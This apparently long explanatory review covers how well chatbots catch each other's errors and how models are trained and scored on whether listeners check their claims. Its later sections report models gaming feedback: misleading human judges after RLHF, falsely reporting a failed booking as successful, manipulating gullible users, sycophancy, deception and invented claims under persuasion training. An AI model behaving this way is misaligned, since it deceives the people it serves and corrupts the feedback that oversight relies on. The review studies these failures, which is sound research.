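These results don't show that people are better fact-checkers than AI, because the human checks all gave a clear and correct verdict and described the publisher's reputation, whereas ChatGPT declined to judge most of the true headlines. The researchers also collected the human-check data a year after the ChatGPT data. They used ChatGPT 3.5 from March 2023, and current models that can search the web should leave far fewer headlines undecided.

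### When two chatbots make the same mistake

A reader who doubts one chatbot can ask another, but the second is a good check only if it gets right what the first got wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. When the first system is the more accurate of the two, the share of its errors that the second exposes by disagreeing is

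1 − (share of false claims both accept) / (share of false claims the first accepts)

Suppose the first system accepts 5 percent of false claims and the second accepts 10 percent. If their errors are independent, 0.5 percent of false claims get past both systems, and the second catches 90 percent of the first one's errors. If the second accepts every false claim that the first accepts, it catches none of them. Each system's accuracy is the same in both cases, so a tester can't judge how good the check is from accuracy figures alone.

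Gorbett and colleagues measured the overlap for 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers that read a verdict from each model's internal activity. On average, the less accurate model exposed about 40 percent of the other's errors. When they used the models' yes-or-no answers instead, the typical figure was between 1 and 16 percent on three of the sets of claims, partly because the models tended to answer yes to everything. The models answered without reasoning first, so current chatbots may do considerably better.

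Choosing a model from a different family helped little. With one type of classifier, it lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

Checking one chatbot against another is most dangerous when both give the same wrong answer, because there is no disagreement to warn the reader. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both missed a multiple-choice question on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, against the 33 percent expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. As chatbots improve, there may be fewer errors to catch, but a second chatbot may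 catch a smaller share of them. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 87 percent of failing models chose the same wrong option.

Asking more models doesn't solve this. On 98.4 percent of questions in the Colombian test, at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine AI judges from seven families carry about as much information as two independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar figure of 2.6 votes for a panel of 21, although that panel outperformed each of its members.

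How often different models make the same error seems to depend on the kind of error. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) looks at code in which models had made up parts of software libraries. More than one model invented the same item in 55 percent of cases involving modules, but in only 25 percent of other cases. It suggests that some inventions come from gaps in training data that affect all the models, while others depend on the context. By the same reasoning, two chatbots might well share a popular misconception about a supplement but not a made-up dosage.

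A second model can help find errors if it is a good enough reviewer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. One review by the model that had written the pieces and one by a different model together found 56.7 percent of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7 percent. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, and a lightweight outside model did no better than the original. So the gain may come from having a better reviewer rather than a different one. Planted errors also differ from the errors a model would make itself, which it is most likely to miss.

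Disagreement between two chatbots is a reliable sign that at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems. Suppose the first chatbot is wrong 20 percent of the time and the second never disagrees with a right answer. If the second disagrees with 90 percent of the first's errors, agreement lowers the chance of an error to 2 percent. If it disagrees with only 40 percent, agreement lowers the chance to 13 percent, and a reader who takes the two for independent sources will stop checking too soon. This may partly explain why participants tracked by Yazan and colleagues were clearly more accurate after using other AI sources only when the original chatbot was right.

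### What to record besides the check

Readers' own impressions are a poor guide to whether a check worked. One participant in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues reported careful web searches and great confidence, but got only half of the yes-or-no questions right, no better than guessing. Comparing people who check with people who don't is also misleading. When people could choose whether to see ChatGPT's opinion of a headline, their belief in false headlines that it had correctly labelled was 29 points higher when they looked than when they didn't. DeVerna and colleagues suspect that many had already made up their minds and wanted confirmation.

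A tester can avoid this problem by encouraging a randomly chosen group of readers to check, as Aslett and colleagues did, and comparing their final answers with those of the other readers. Recording answers before and after each check also shows how often checking corrected a wrong answer or replaced a right one with a wrong one, although asking for a first answer can change how people behave.

The tester also needs to know which source the reader consulted and whether it could have exposed the error. Checking a different website may not help, because an article summarising the supplement trial could also fail to mention that the trial had no placebo group. Reading the trial itself would reveal the problem, even though the chatbot used the same source. If readers might consult other chatbots, the tester can ask the most popular ones the test questions beforehand and note which mistakes they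 share with the one under test.

Gorbett and colleagues suggest a method that works when nobody knows the right answers. It asks both systems about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is less than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is more than 72. If both systems accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is true. The method misses cases where both systems consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

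With these records, a tester can report attempted and successful checks separately. Suppose a new wording raises the share of wrong claims that readers check from 30 to 40 percent, but readers consult worse sources, so the share of checks that succeed falls from 50 to 30 percent. Successful checks then fall from 15 to 12 percent of wrong claims, even though readers check more often. The chatbot is partly responsible if its wording or links led readers to those sources. If it conveyed its doubt accurately and the search engine returned bad pages, the attempted checks are better evidence of its honesty, and the successful ones show whether that honesty helped readers.

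## Training a model on how listeners respond

A lab that can score answers by what listeners do next can also train a model on those scores. The model writes several answers to each question, the lab records how listeners respond, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. In December 2026, two searches of research papers found no system trained on what real listeners check, though companies may have unpublished ones. The published methods use responses that are easier to collect, mostly from simulated listeners.

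### Ten answers and a listener

The closest early method is LACIE (Listener-Aware Calibration for Implicit and Explicit confidence), from Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024). It is meant to make a model sound sure when it is right and unsure when it is wrong, whether the model expresses its confidence with a percentage, a hedge or its tone.

They took 10,000 trivia questions with known answers and had a language model, Mistral-7B, answer each one ten times in a sentence or two. A program marked each response right or wrong, then replaced the answer itself with a placeholder, leaving only the surrounding words. Another copy of Mistral-7B played the listener, with instructions to pretend to know nothing about the world and to accept answers that sounded confident. Without the placeholder, the listener tended to accept whatever it would have answered itself, however the response was worded.

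The listener gave a probability of accepting each response, and the researchers counted a response as accepted if this was above the median for the training data, 0.66. They then ranked the four possible outcomes:

1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one (equally good).
2. The listener rejects a right answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

Finally, they paired differently ranked responses to the same question, which gave 13,785 pairs. They then trained the model to make the better response in each pair more probable relative to the worse one.

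Accepting a wrong answer ranks last because the listener may act on it, while a listener who rejects a right answer only loses its benefit. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also cite earlier work in which overconfident errors did lasting damage to people's trust in a system. They call their ranking conservative and accept that it may not suit products where usability matters more than safety. The ranking also only orders the outcomes, so a wrong drug dose counts the same as a wrong release date for a film.

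### What the training changed

The main result is a rise in AUROC, the probability that the listener is more inclined to accept a randomly chosen right answer than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across three models, the average rose from about 0.55 to 0.75, a gain of 20.7 points. Training the same models on correctness alone, with no listener, left them 13.3 points behind LACIE, so most of the gain seems to come from training with the listener.

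Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then tested answers from Mistral-7B on five people, who played a trivia game with a "teammate" and accepted or rejected its answers. Leaving out questions that people already knew, the results were:

| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answer, rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answer, accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Remaining cases | 10 | 24 |

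In this small test, people accepted 47 percent fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones, which is encouraging. Some of the improvement may come from the model answering less often, since "I don't know" can't mislead anybody. On a larger set of trivia questions, Mistral-7B gave no answer 25 percent of the time after training, up from less than 1 percent, although none of the training examples was a refusal. Most of the refusals were on questions the original model had got wrong, but 33 percent were on questions it had got right. It had been right on 62 percent of the questions that the trained model still answered.

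The trained model also became more emphatic when it was right. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked in, it answered "December", stated 100 percent confidence, and explained, "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The researchers warn that people may find this annoying.

Neither the simulated listener nor the people in the human test could check an answer. The simulated listener could only answer yes or no, and the instructions told people not to google the answers. The results show that people became more sceptical of wrong answers, but not that they would have looked anything up.

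### Adding a third action

A reader who sees the "one small trial" answer about the herbal supplement would do better to read the trial than to accept or reject the answer outright. A training reward could account for this option by using L (the loss from acting on a wrong claim), c (the effort a check takes) and d (the chance that a check finds an error) from the checking model. The reward also needs B, the benefit a listener loses by rejecting a correct claim.

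| Listener's action | Claim is right | Claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | −L |
| Check | −c | −c − (1 − d)L |
| Reject | −B | 0 |

The term (1 − d)L is the average loss from errors that a check misses. As long as L is larger than B, the rows for accepting and rejecting rank the four outcomes as LACIE does. The table therefore extends LACIE by assigning a size to each outcome's gain or loss.

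In an invented case, L is 10, c is 1 and d is 0.8. Nobody rejects the claim outright. Confident wording leads 10 percent of listeners to check and doubtful wording leads 80 percent to check, whether or not the claim is right. The average rewards are:

| Wording | Claim is right | Claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | −0.1 | −9.3 |
| Doubtful | −0.8 | −4.4 |

When the wrong claim is worded confidently, nine in ten listeners accept it and lose 10 each. The tenth checks and loses 3 on average, so the overall average is −9.3.

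It is uncertain which column applies when the model writes. If the model has a probability s of being wrong, doubtful wording gets a higher average reward when s is above 12.5 percent, which is also the point above which checking is worthwhile for the reader. Different checking rates would change the size of the advantage but not this threshold, because each extra check is worth s × d × L − c on average. Training on this reward should therefore push the model to sound doubtful about claims that are worth checking and confident about the rest.

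### Why correctness needs its own reward

In the bottom row of the reward table, a wrong claim that every listener rejects earns 0, as much as a right claim that every listener accepts. A model could therefore get the highest possible reward by giving absurd answers in a hesitant voice.

LACIE has a milder version of this problem. When the listener rejected both a right and a wrong answer, the ranking preferred the wrong one, because the listener was correct to reject it. Such pairs made up a fifth of the training data. They make sense as a lesson about wording, because a wrong answer should sound more doubtful than a right one, but they also make the wrong answer more probable. This seems to have done little harm. When Mistral-7B did answer, it was right 59 percent of the time before training and 60 percent afterwards, perhaps because two-fifths of the pairs favoured a right answer over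 a wrong one.

If listeners can only accept an answer or check it, the reward can instead depend much more on correctness than on wording. With the figures from the invented case, a model that is wrong 5 percent of the time and always sounds confident averages a reward of −0.56. A model that is wrong 20 percent of the time, but sounds doubtful exactly when it is wrong, averages −0.96. Readers do better with the first model, so its higher reward is fair. But a lab that used the reward to measure wording would prefer the first model, even though it never shows doubt.

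A lab can avoid both problems by giving one reward for a right claim and a separate one for wording. To calculate the wording reward, the lab would score several wordings of the same claim and subtract their average from each score. For the wrong claim in the invented case, the average is −6.85, so doubtful wording gets +2.45 and confident wording gets −2.45. For the right claim, confident wording gets +0.35 and doubtful wording gets −0.35. The model is then rewarded for expressing doubt about a wrong claim, but not for being wrong. To train for honesty more directly, the lab could replace the verdict on the claim with the model's own estimate of s, as the doubt-based score does.

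*Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (Gambashidze, Li and colleagues, 2025) already separates correctness from persuasiveness in another setting. A model predicts which of two pictures people will prefer and writes out its reasoning. A second model, the listener, which the training leaves unchanged, reads the reasoning without the final answer and gives a probability for each picture. The first model earns half a point for the right choice, plus half the amount by which the listener's probability for the right picture exceeds 50 percent. The listener made little difference on a standard test (67.4 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 without it), but it helped more on pictures from newer image generators. It also reduced the share of answers that contradicted the model's reasoning from 10.1 to 8.3 percent.

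The listener's part of that reward never falls below zero, so reasoning that convinces the listener of the wrong picture gets the same listener reward as reasoning that leaves the listener undecided. A reward for checking shouldn't copy this, because it doesn't penalize the outcome that LACIE treats as the worst.

### Rewarding readers' forecasts

The three-action reward needs values for L, c and d, which vary between readers. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need for these values by rewarding a model for how well a reader can predict the truth after reading its text. The paper calls a model linguistically calibrated if the probabilities readers form match how often the answers are right.

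The model first practiced expressing doubt. For each topic, it wrote many paragraphs, and another model merged them into one whose stated confidence in each claim reflected how often the claim had appeared. The first model then trained on the merged paragraphs.

In the second stage, the model writes a paragraph on the topic of a trivia question. A simulated reader gets the question and the paragraph, lists the possible answers it finds in the paragraph, and gives each a probability. The reward is essentially the logarithm of the probability on the right answer. This is about −0.1 if the reader gave that answer 90 percent, −0.5 for 60 percent and −4.6 for 1 percent, so the model gets a large penalty for making the reader nearly certain of something false.

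The logarithm also discourages exaggeration, because the average score is highest when the reader's forecast matches the true chance. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the first is right 60 percent of the time in cases like this one. A paragraph that leads the reader to give the first answer a 60 percent chance scores −0.67 on average, while one that leads the reader to 90 percent scores −0.98.

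Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in this way and compared it with a version trained only to be correct. Both people and simulated readers made much better calibrated forecasts with the first model, and their forecasts were about as accurate. Calibration also improved in short biographies, which the model had not been trained on. One of these, about the Formula One designer Rory Byrne, gives his birthplace as uncertain, either Ireland or Scotland. Byrne is South African, so the doubt was appropriate, but a reader who trusted the two options would still have been wrong.

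A good forecast gives the reader q, the probability that a claim is wrong, and leaves the rest of the decision to them. This is an advantage over a reward with one fixed L, because the same sentence can serve someone who is only curious about the supplement and someone about to take it, although only the second may need to open the trial. The weakness is that the experimenters asked readers for a probability and told them to ignore what they already knew. Someone reading an answer at home may never form a probability, or may not act on it. It therefore makes sense to train on forecasts, and researchers could then measure checking rates to see whether readers act on them.

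### Feedback after the outcome

Many chatbots have been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare answers and training favours the kinds they like. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that someone who rates a conversation as soon as it ends has to guess how well its advice will turn out. The chatbot's words can influence that guess, so training may reward optimism instead of good advice.

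Their alternative is to simulate the outcome first and collect the rating afterwards. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale had it. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the one trained on hindsight ratings correctly said that none did. The simulated outcome comes from information about the products, not from the conversation, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by raising the customer's hopes.

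The ratings used in training came from a language model, but Liang and colleagues tested the two chatbots on 200 people. They scored each person 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
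| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well the person did | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings were about as satisfied at first, but on average they would have done better by buying nothing. This result is a strong argument against using initial satisfaction as a proxy for later outcomes.

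Participants could ask the chatbot about the products but couldn't look them up elsewhere, so the experiment doesn't show whether the more honest chatbot would have changed how they checked its claims. Some claims are also harder to judge in hindsight than others. A customer can see whether a television has 8K resolution as soon as it arrives, but someone who takes the supplement for a month may feel less anxious for unrelated reasons and give the "clinical research" answer a good rating. Whether they opened the trial is known within minutes and doesn't depend on whether they happen to feel better later.

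### Penalties without a listener

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) propose Reinforced Hesitation, which gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. The method doesn't involve a listener. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − λ(1 − p), so it should answer only when p is above λ/(1 + λ), which is about 91 percent when λ is 10.

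The researchers turned to training because instructions had almost no effect. They told 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that wrong answers would lose up to 100 points. The models typically declined to answer less than 1 percent of the time, even though more than 10 percent of their answers were wrong.

Training worked better. These are the results for a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics problems, with approximate figures where the other rates imply them:

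| Penalty λ | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 almost halved the errors and lost only one right answer per hundred problems. Raising the penalty to 10 removed another 3.5 errors per hundred but also about 25 right answers, or seven for each error avoided. That is worthwhile only if an error does far more harm than a missing answer.

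"I don't know" also leaves the reader with nothing specific to check. Someone who reads the "one small trial" answer knows where to look and what the weakness is, so checking is easier and more likely to succeed. The method gives a right answer a full point whether it expresses doubt or confidence, so the model has no incentive to express doubt within an answer.

Mohamadi and colleagues use the refusals to pass problems from one model to another. When a cautious model declines a problem, a slightly less cautious one tries it, and so on down to a model trained with no penalty. On the mathematics problems, this chain got 90.0 percent right with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem, but about 10 percent of its answers were wrong, nearly as many as with the no-penalty model alone. Stopping before the no-penalty model reduced errors to 6.9 percent and right answers to 88.5 percent.

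They also trained a single model with varying penalties and stated the current penalty in each prompt. Its refusal rate changed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across models trained separately for each penalty. A chatbot trained on one average value of L may similarly fail to adjust to the stakes, showing about the same doubt to someone choosing a film as to someone choosing a drug dose, even if both explain their situation.

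### Simulated listeners compared with people

LACIE, linguistic calibration and hindsight feedback all used simulated listeners in training, and all three improved results in tests with people. This is good evidence that a crude simulated listener can be useful. But the people in those tests accepted answers, made forecasts or bought televisions. A simulation could be good enough for those tasks and still be wrong about whether people verify an answer.

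*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It uses results from an earlier experiment, Rel-A.I., in which 50 people saw only the beginning of an AI system's answer, worded to sound certain, moderately sure or unsure. They then chose whether to rely on the rest or look up the answer themselves. Wang and Hu gave language models the same choice. The table shows how often people and four of the models chose to rely on the answer, averaged over five subject areas.

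| Listener | Certain | Moderately sure | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 54% | 9% |
| Mistral Small | 43% | 33% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 35% | 22% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 14% | 1% |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 93% | 93% | 77% |

Wording had a very large effect on whether people said they would look something up. The figures probably overstate its effect on real checking, because participants couldn't see the answer and had little besides the wording to judge by.

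In the second of two tests, the researchers read off the probability of each choice instead of sampling decisions. Mistral Small was the most accurate of the four models in this test, but its average error was still 22.5 percentage points. Always guessing people's overall average, whatever the wording, would have given an average error of 27.2 points. The smallest model in the study, Qwen2.5 0.5B, chose to look up every answer. Training against such a listener would be pointless because every wording would get the same response.

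But all four models in the table relied more on openings that expressed certainty than on ones that expressed doubt, as people did. Under the three-action reward, which wording is better for a given claim depends only on the direction of the listener's response, not its size. A listener's general level of trust doesn't affect LACIE either, because the median cut-off always splits the training responses in half. This may explain why training with a listener as unrealistic as Mistral-7B improved a model's results with people. A listener that gets only the direction right could still be good enough for training, although it would be useless for estimating how many readers will check.

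The models were poor at simulating finer distinctions. People relied on answers about mathematics more than on answers about law, by about 7 to 9 points. Qwen2.5 72B showed a gap of 53 points when the opening sounded certain, and Mistral 7B showed a gap in the opposite direction. In the original version of the task, none of the models did better than assuming no difference between subjects. Once training has removed the obvious overconfidence, the remaining choices are likely to be between similar wordings, and a simulated listener could easily prefer the wrong one.

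Wang and Hu tested no frontier models, and newer models might do better, but evidence from customer service suggests general ability isn't enough. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated customers. The best simulation scored 76.0 on an index of similarity to human behaviour, while one group of people scored 92.7 when compared with another. Outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably more realistic.

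The simulated customers were unrealistically easy to deal with. When playing a customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49 percent of its messages, compared with 15 percent for people. Simulated customers also gave complete information at the start and made fewer accusations when something went wrong. The service agent completed 63.6 percent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers. A listener with these habits would probably challenge too few answers, so a model trained against it would get too little reward for admitting doubt. Instructing one simulator to behave more like a person made some of its habits more realistic but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

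*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants from four countries, found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model simulated the customer. The models were worst at simulating speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A chatbot trained on simulated listeners might therefore learn to signal doubt in ways that work less well for these speakers.

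### Building more varied listeners

Researchers can specify how a simulated listener changes its mind instead of asking a model to act like a typical person. Cheng, Shen and colleagues did this in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), using evidence from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A prosecutor reveals evidence in stages, and a simulated court uses an equation to update its belief in the defendant's guilt.

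One of the equations raises the strength of the new evidence to a power, β. A perfectly rational listener has a β of 1, and a listener who underreacts has a lower one. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the supplement is useless, and the weaknesses of the trial would lead a rational reader to raise that to 25 percent. A reader with a β of 0.5 would raise it to about 12 percent, and one with a β of 0.3 to about 8 percent. Checking is worthwhile only above 10 percent, so the reader with a β of 0.3 won't open the trial unless the chatbot describes the weaknesses more forcefully. A lab that trained a model only on rational listeners would not account for this reader.

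Cheng and colleagues found that large models could follow such equations when prompted, but small ones could not. Further training reduced the small models' errors by 26.5 percent in settings they hadn't trained on. Those errors are measured against the equations, so the improvement doesn't show that the listeners behave like people. Persuaders trained on a range of listeners were 2.5 to 12 percent better at shifting beliefs than those trained only on rational listeners, even when the listener was GPT-5-mini. Training on varied listeners could also help a chatbot convey doubt to more kinds of reader, or talk more of them out of checking.

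Another approach is to learn from real users' messages. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write replies that a language-model judge couldn't tell from a particular user's own. They capped the reward so the model gained nothing extra by seeming much more human than the real user. In a test with people, participants couldn't reliably pick out the real user. When shown a real reply and a simulated one, they picked the simulated reply as real 57 percent of the time in chatbot conversations and 50 percent of the time in Reddit discussions.

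A simulated listener's convincing replies are also weak evidence that it checks claims the way real listeners do. Chat messages leave out checks made elsewhere, so a simulator could imitate every message perfectly and still provide no information about who checked.

### What real listeners would cost

Recording whether people actually check would avoid some of these problems, and it might cost less than researchers assume. LACIE used about 100,000 judgements from its simulated listener. In the human test, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues paid $1.66 for 20 judgements, or about 8 cents each. At that rate, 100,000 human judgements would have cost about $8,300 before bonuses and fees. People who are free to search need more time. If each judgement took three minutes at the same hourly rate of about $15, the total would be about $75,000, which a large lab could afford.

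Because people's checking habits differ so much, a lab could show each person several wordings and record whether they check the answers. It could then train a simulated listener on these records and use that listener to train the chatbot. Zhou and colleagues recommend using one set of human conversations to improve a simulator and another to test it. A simulator of checking should also be tested on different people and topics, since it might otherwise learn which trivia questions people tend to look up instead of how they respond to doubt.

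The browser-tracking experiment by Yazan and colleagues recorded about 1,200 decisions on whether to check. That is far too few to train a simulated listener from scratch, but it might be enough to reject a bad one. A simulated listener that checked selectively on those questions would fail to match the data, because most participants either always checked or never did.

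## How a checking score can be gamed, and what it is fit for

A model trained on a checking score can learn tricks that raise the score without helping readers. A lab that publishes the score without training on it can still make its model look better than it is, for example by choosing easy questions. Some of these tricks work on the checking rate but not on the checking gap, and others work on the gap but not on expected loss.

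### Hedges, links and easy questions

The simplest way to game the score is to hedge everything, and the checking gap already exposes this. But a short test will not show that readers gradually stop paying attention to hedges they see all day.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured this kind of fading. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded phone apps from a store the researchers had built. Before each download, a warning listed the app's permissions. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app with one of four permissions, such as deleting photos. At first, students refused 87 percent of these apps. By the end, those who always saw the same style of warning refused 55 percent, and those who saw the style change refused 76 percent. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, and someone who uses a chatbot at work could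 easily see more hedges than that.

*The Fog of Warnings* reports that people who get used to ordinary notifications also respond less to security warnings, and that making the warnings look or work differently reduces the problem. Similarly, a chatbot that hedges about film release dates could weaken its own warning about a drug dose. The chatbot could vary its hedges, but the novelty would draw attention to right answers as well as wrong ones, so it makes more sense to save hedges for claims that need them.

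Readers can also learn to correct for a chatbot's habits. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people adjusted over repeated trials to an AI system with biased confidence scores, and their decisions became more accurate. But they could learn only by finding out when the system was wrong, and chatbot users often don't find out.

Extra links also raise the checking rate. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people who saw five citations were more likely to check one than people who saw only one. Some of the citations were random, and checking a random citation counted the same as checking any other. To keep extra links from inflating the score, a tester can count a click only if the page is relevant to the claim, and can give every wording the same number of links when comparing tone.

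Readers' votes do not reliably penalise answers padded with irrelevant citations. In *Search Arena* (2025), where people compared answers from chatbots that search the web, irrelevant citations increased an answer's popularity almost as much as supporting ones did (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Votes on answers about scientific literature seem more reliable. In *SciArena* (2025), people favoured supporting citations and marked down irrelevant or contradicting ones. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people preferred fewer citations from more varied sources, and penalised mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list. The subject may explain the difference, or the voters may have been better at judging sources.

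Easy questions inflate the checking gap, because readers will doubt an absurd error however the chatbot words it. The best remedy is to have outsiders choose the questions, use the same ones for every chatbot, and subtract the gap that a baseline wording produces on them. If a chatbot's gap is 40 points and the baseline's is 38, the chatbot's own wording has added only two points. A tester should also count refusals, since a chatbot that declines every hard question leaves only easy ones to score.

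### Charm and reassurance

A friendlier tone can make listeners check less without changing the gap between their checking rates on wrong and right claims. Suppose it cuts checking from 60 to 30 percent on wrong claims and from 40 to 10 percent on right ones. The gap is 20 points before and after. With the values from the invented example (a fifth of claims wrong, L at 10, d at 0.8 and c at 1), the expected loss rises from 1.48 to 1.66, so that score does reflect the problem.

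If each check adds c = 2 to the loss, however, the loss falls from 1.92 to 1.80, and the charm looks like an improvement. If that value of c is right, readers are better off, because they skip checks that aren't worth making. But a lab could get a good score for a soothing chatbot by assuming a high c. Testers should therefore estimate c from the time readers spend checking. They also need readers' final answers, because a warm tone can make readers agree more often without changing how often they check.

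Warnings on some answers can reassure readers about the rest. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested a browser extension in which a second AI model reviewed each answer from ChatGPT or Claude and flagged problems such as overconfidence. The extension hid its flags from the 45 participants for one week, then showed them for a week. After a flagged answer, participants asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot 8.7 percent of the time when the flags were hidden and 10.8 percent when they were visible, a difference that could be chance. Challenges and corrections rose from 2.4 to 6.2 percent, but requests for sources fell from 5.0 to 3.1 percent.

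Nearly all participants said the extension had made them more aware of possible harms, yet they reported less of all five checking habits in the week they could see its flags. Only the drop in seeking other viewpoints was statistically significant, and the week with hidden flags always came first, so other changes between the weeks could explain the drop. Some participants described the extension as a safety net, and one felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". A chatbot that marks most of its errors could also lead readers to check less, leaving them more exposed to the errors it doesn't mark. Testers can see whether this happens by reporting the checking rate on unmarked errors separately.

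### What training for approval has produced

Data on approval is easier to collect than data on whether people check, so most of the evidence about gaming comes from models trained to please or persuade. The best-known experiment provides weaker evidence than it first appeared to. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on a reward meant to imitate human judgments, then asked people to judge the models' answers to questions about long stories. People had the story but only three minutes. In one set-up, they approved 41.0 percent of wrong answers before the training and 65.1 percent after it, although the model had barely become more accurate. On programming tasks, approval of wrong programs rose by 18.3 percentage points.

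The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* found serious flaws in that paper's training. The reward model never received the story, and the model that wrote the answers received too little of it to work out the answers to about 87 percent of the questions. When Aaryan Chandna and Lukas Fluri reran one of the three set-ups with the full story and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. They didn't repeat the tests on people. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design.

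We can therefore learn little about ordinary training from the original result. It does fit the simpler point that a judge who can't look anything up can reward an answer only for how convincing it sounds. When Chandna and Fluri again withheld most of the story, even the newer model did little better than guessing, which is a reason to train with listeners who can check.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. It learned to report that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip. In a therapy task, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in gullible users while treating the others normally, even when only 2 percent of users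 were gullible. Using an AI judge to filter out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

This would barely change an average checking score. If a chatbot persuaded 2 percent of its users never to check, and the rest went on checking half the time, the overall rate would fall by one percentage point. A test that shows each reader one answer would need about 78,000 readers to detect that reliably. It would be far cheaper to recruit people who seldom check or who trust chatbots a lot, and to report their results separately.

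Something similar happened in a real product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The update included a new reward based on users' ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery. The update had done well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

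Later experiments point the same way. *Machine Bullshit* reports that training on human feedback raised satisfaction but also made paltering and other misleading language more common. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3 percent rise in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5 percent rise in social media engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation, even though the models were told to stay truthful.

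Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models as prosecutors on the Old Bailey trials, rewarding them for moving a simulated juror towards conviction. Against a stubborn juror, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Later versions of the model were also worse at recognising the same inventions as false when the researchers asked about them. That could undermine the doubt-based score, unless the lab takes the model's estimates of its doubt from a copy saved before training.

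All of these rewards favour approval or belief whether or not the claim is true. A reward that penalises the acceptance of wrong claims, as LACIE's ranking does, removes much of the incentive to mislead, but not the incentive to exploit quirks of a simulated listener. The trained prosecutors wrote lines such as "I urge you to update your belief", which a real juror might find strange. Wang and Hu found another possible quirk in Mistral Small. When an answer began confidently, the model was on average 13.3 points more likely to rely on it if the AI's stated specialty matched the question. A chatbot trained against this listener might learn to introduce itself as an expert in whatever the user asks about. This could work on people too, but nobody has run the equivalent experiment with them. The best safeguard is to test the trained model on people who played no part in training it.

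### Time, privacy and steering

Checking takes up readers' time. Suppose someone reads 20 claims a day from a chatbot, and new wording leads them to check an additional 10 percent of those claims, at three minutes each. That adds six minutes a day, or about 36 hours a year. The score should include those hours because readers spend them, not the lab that wants a better score.

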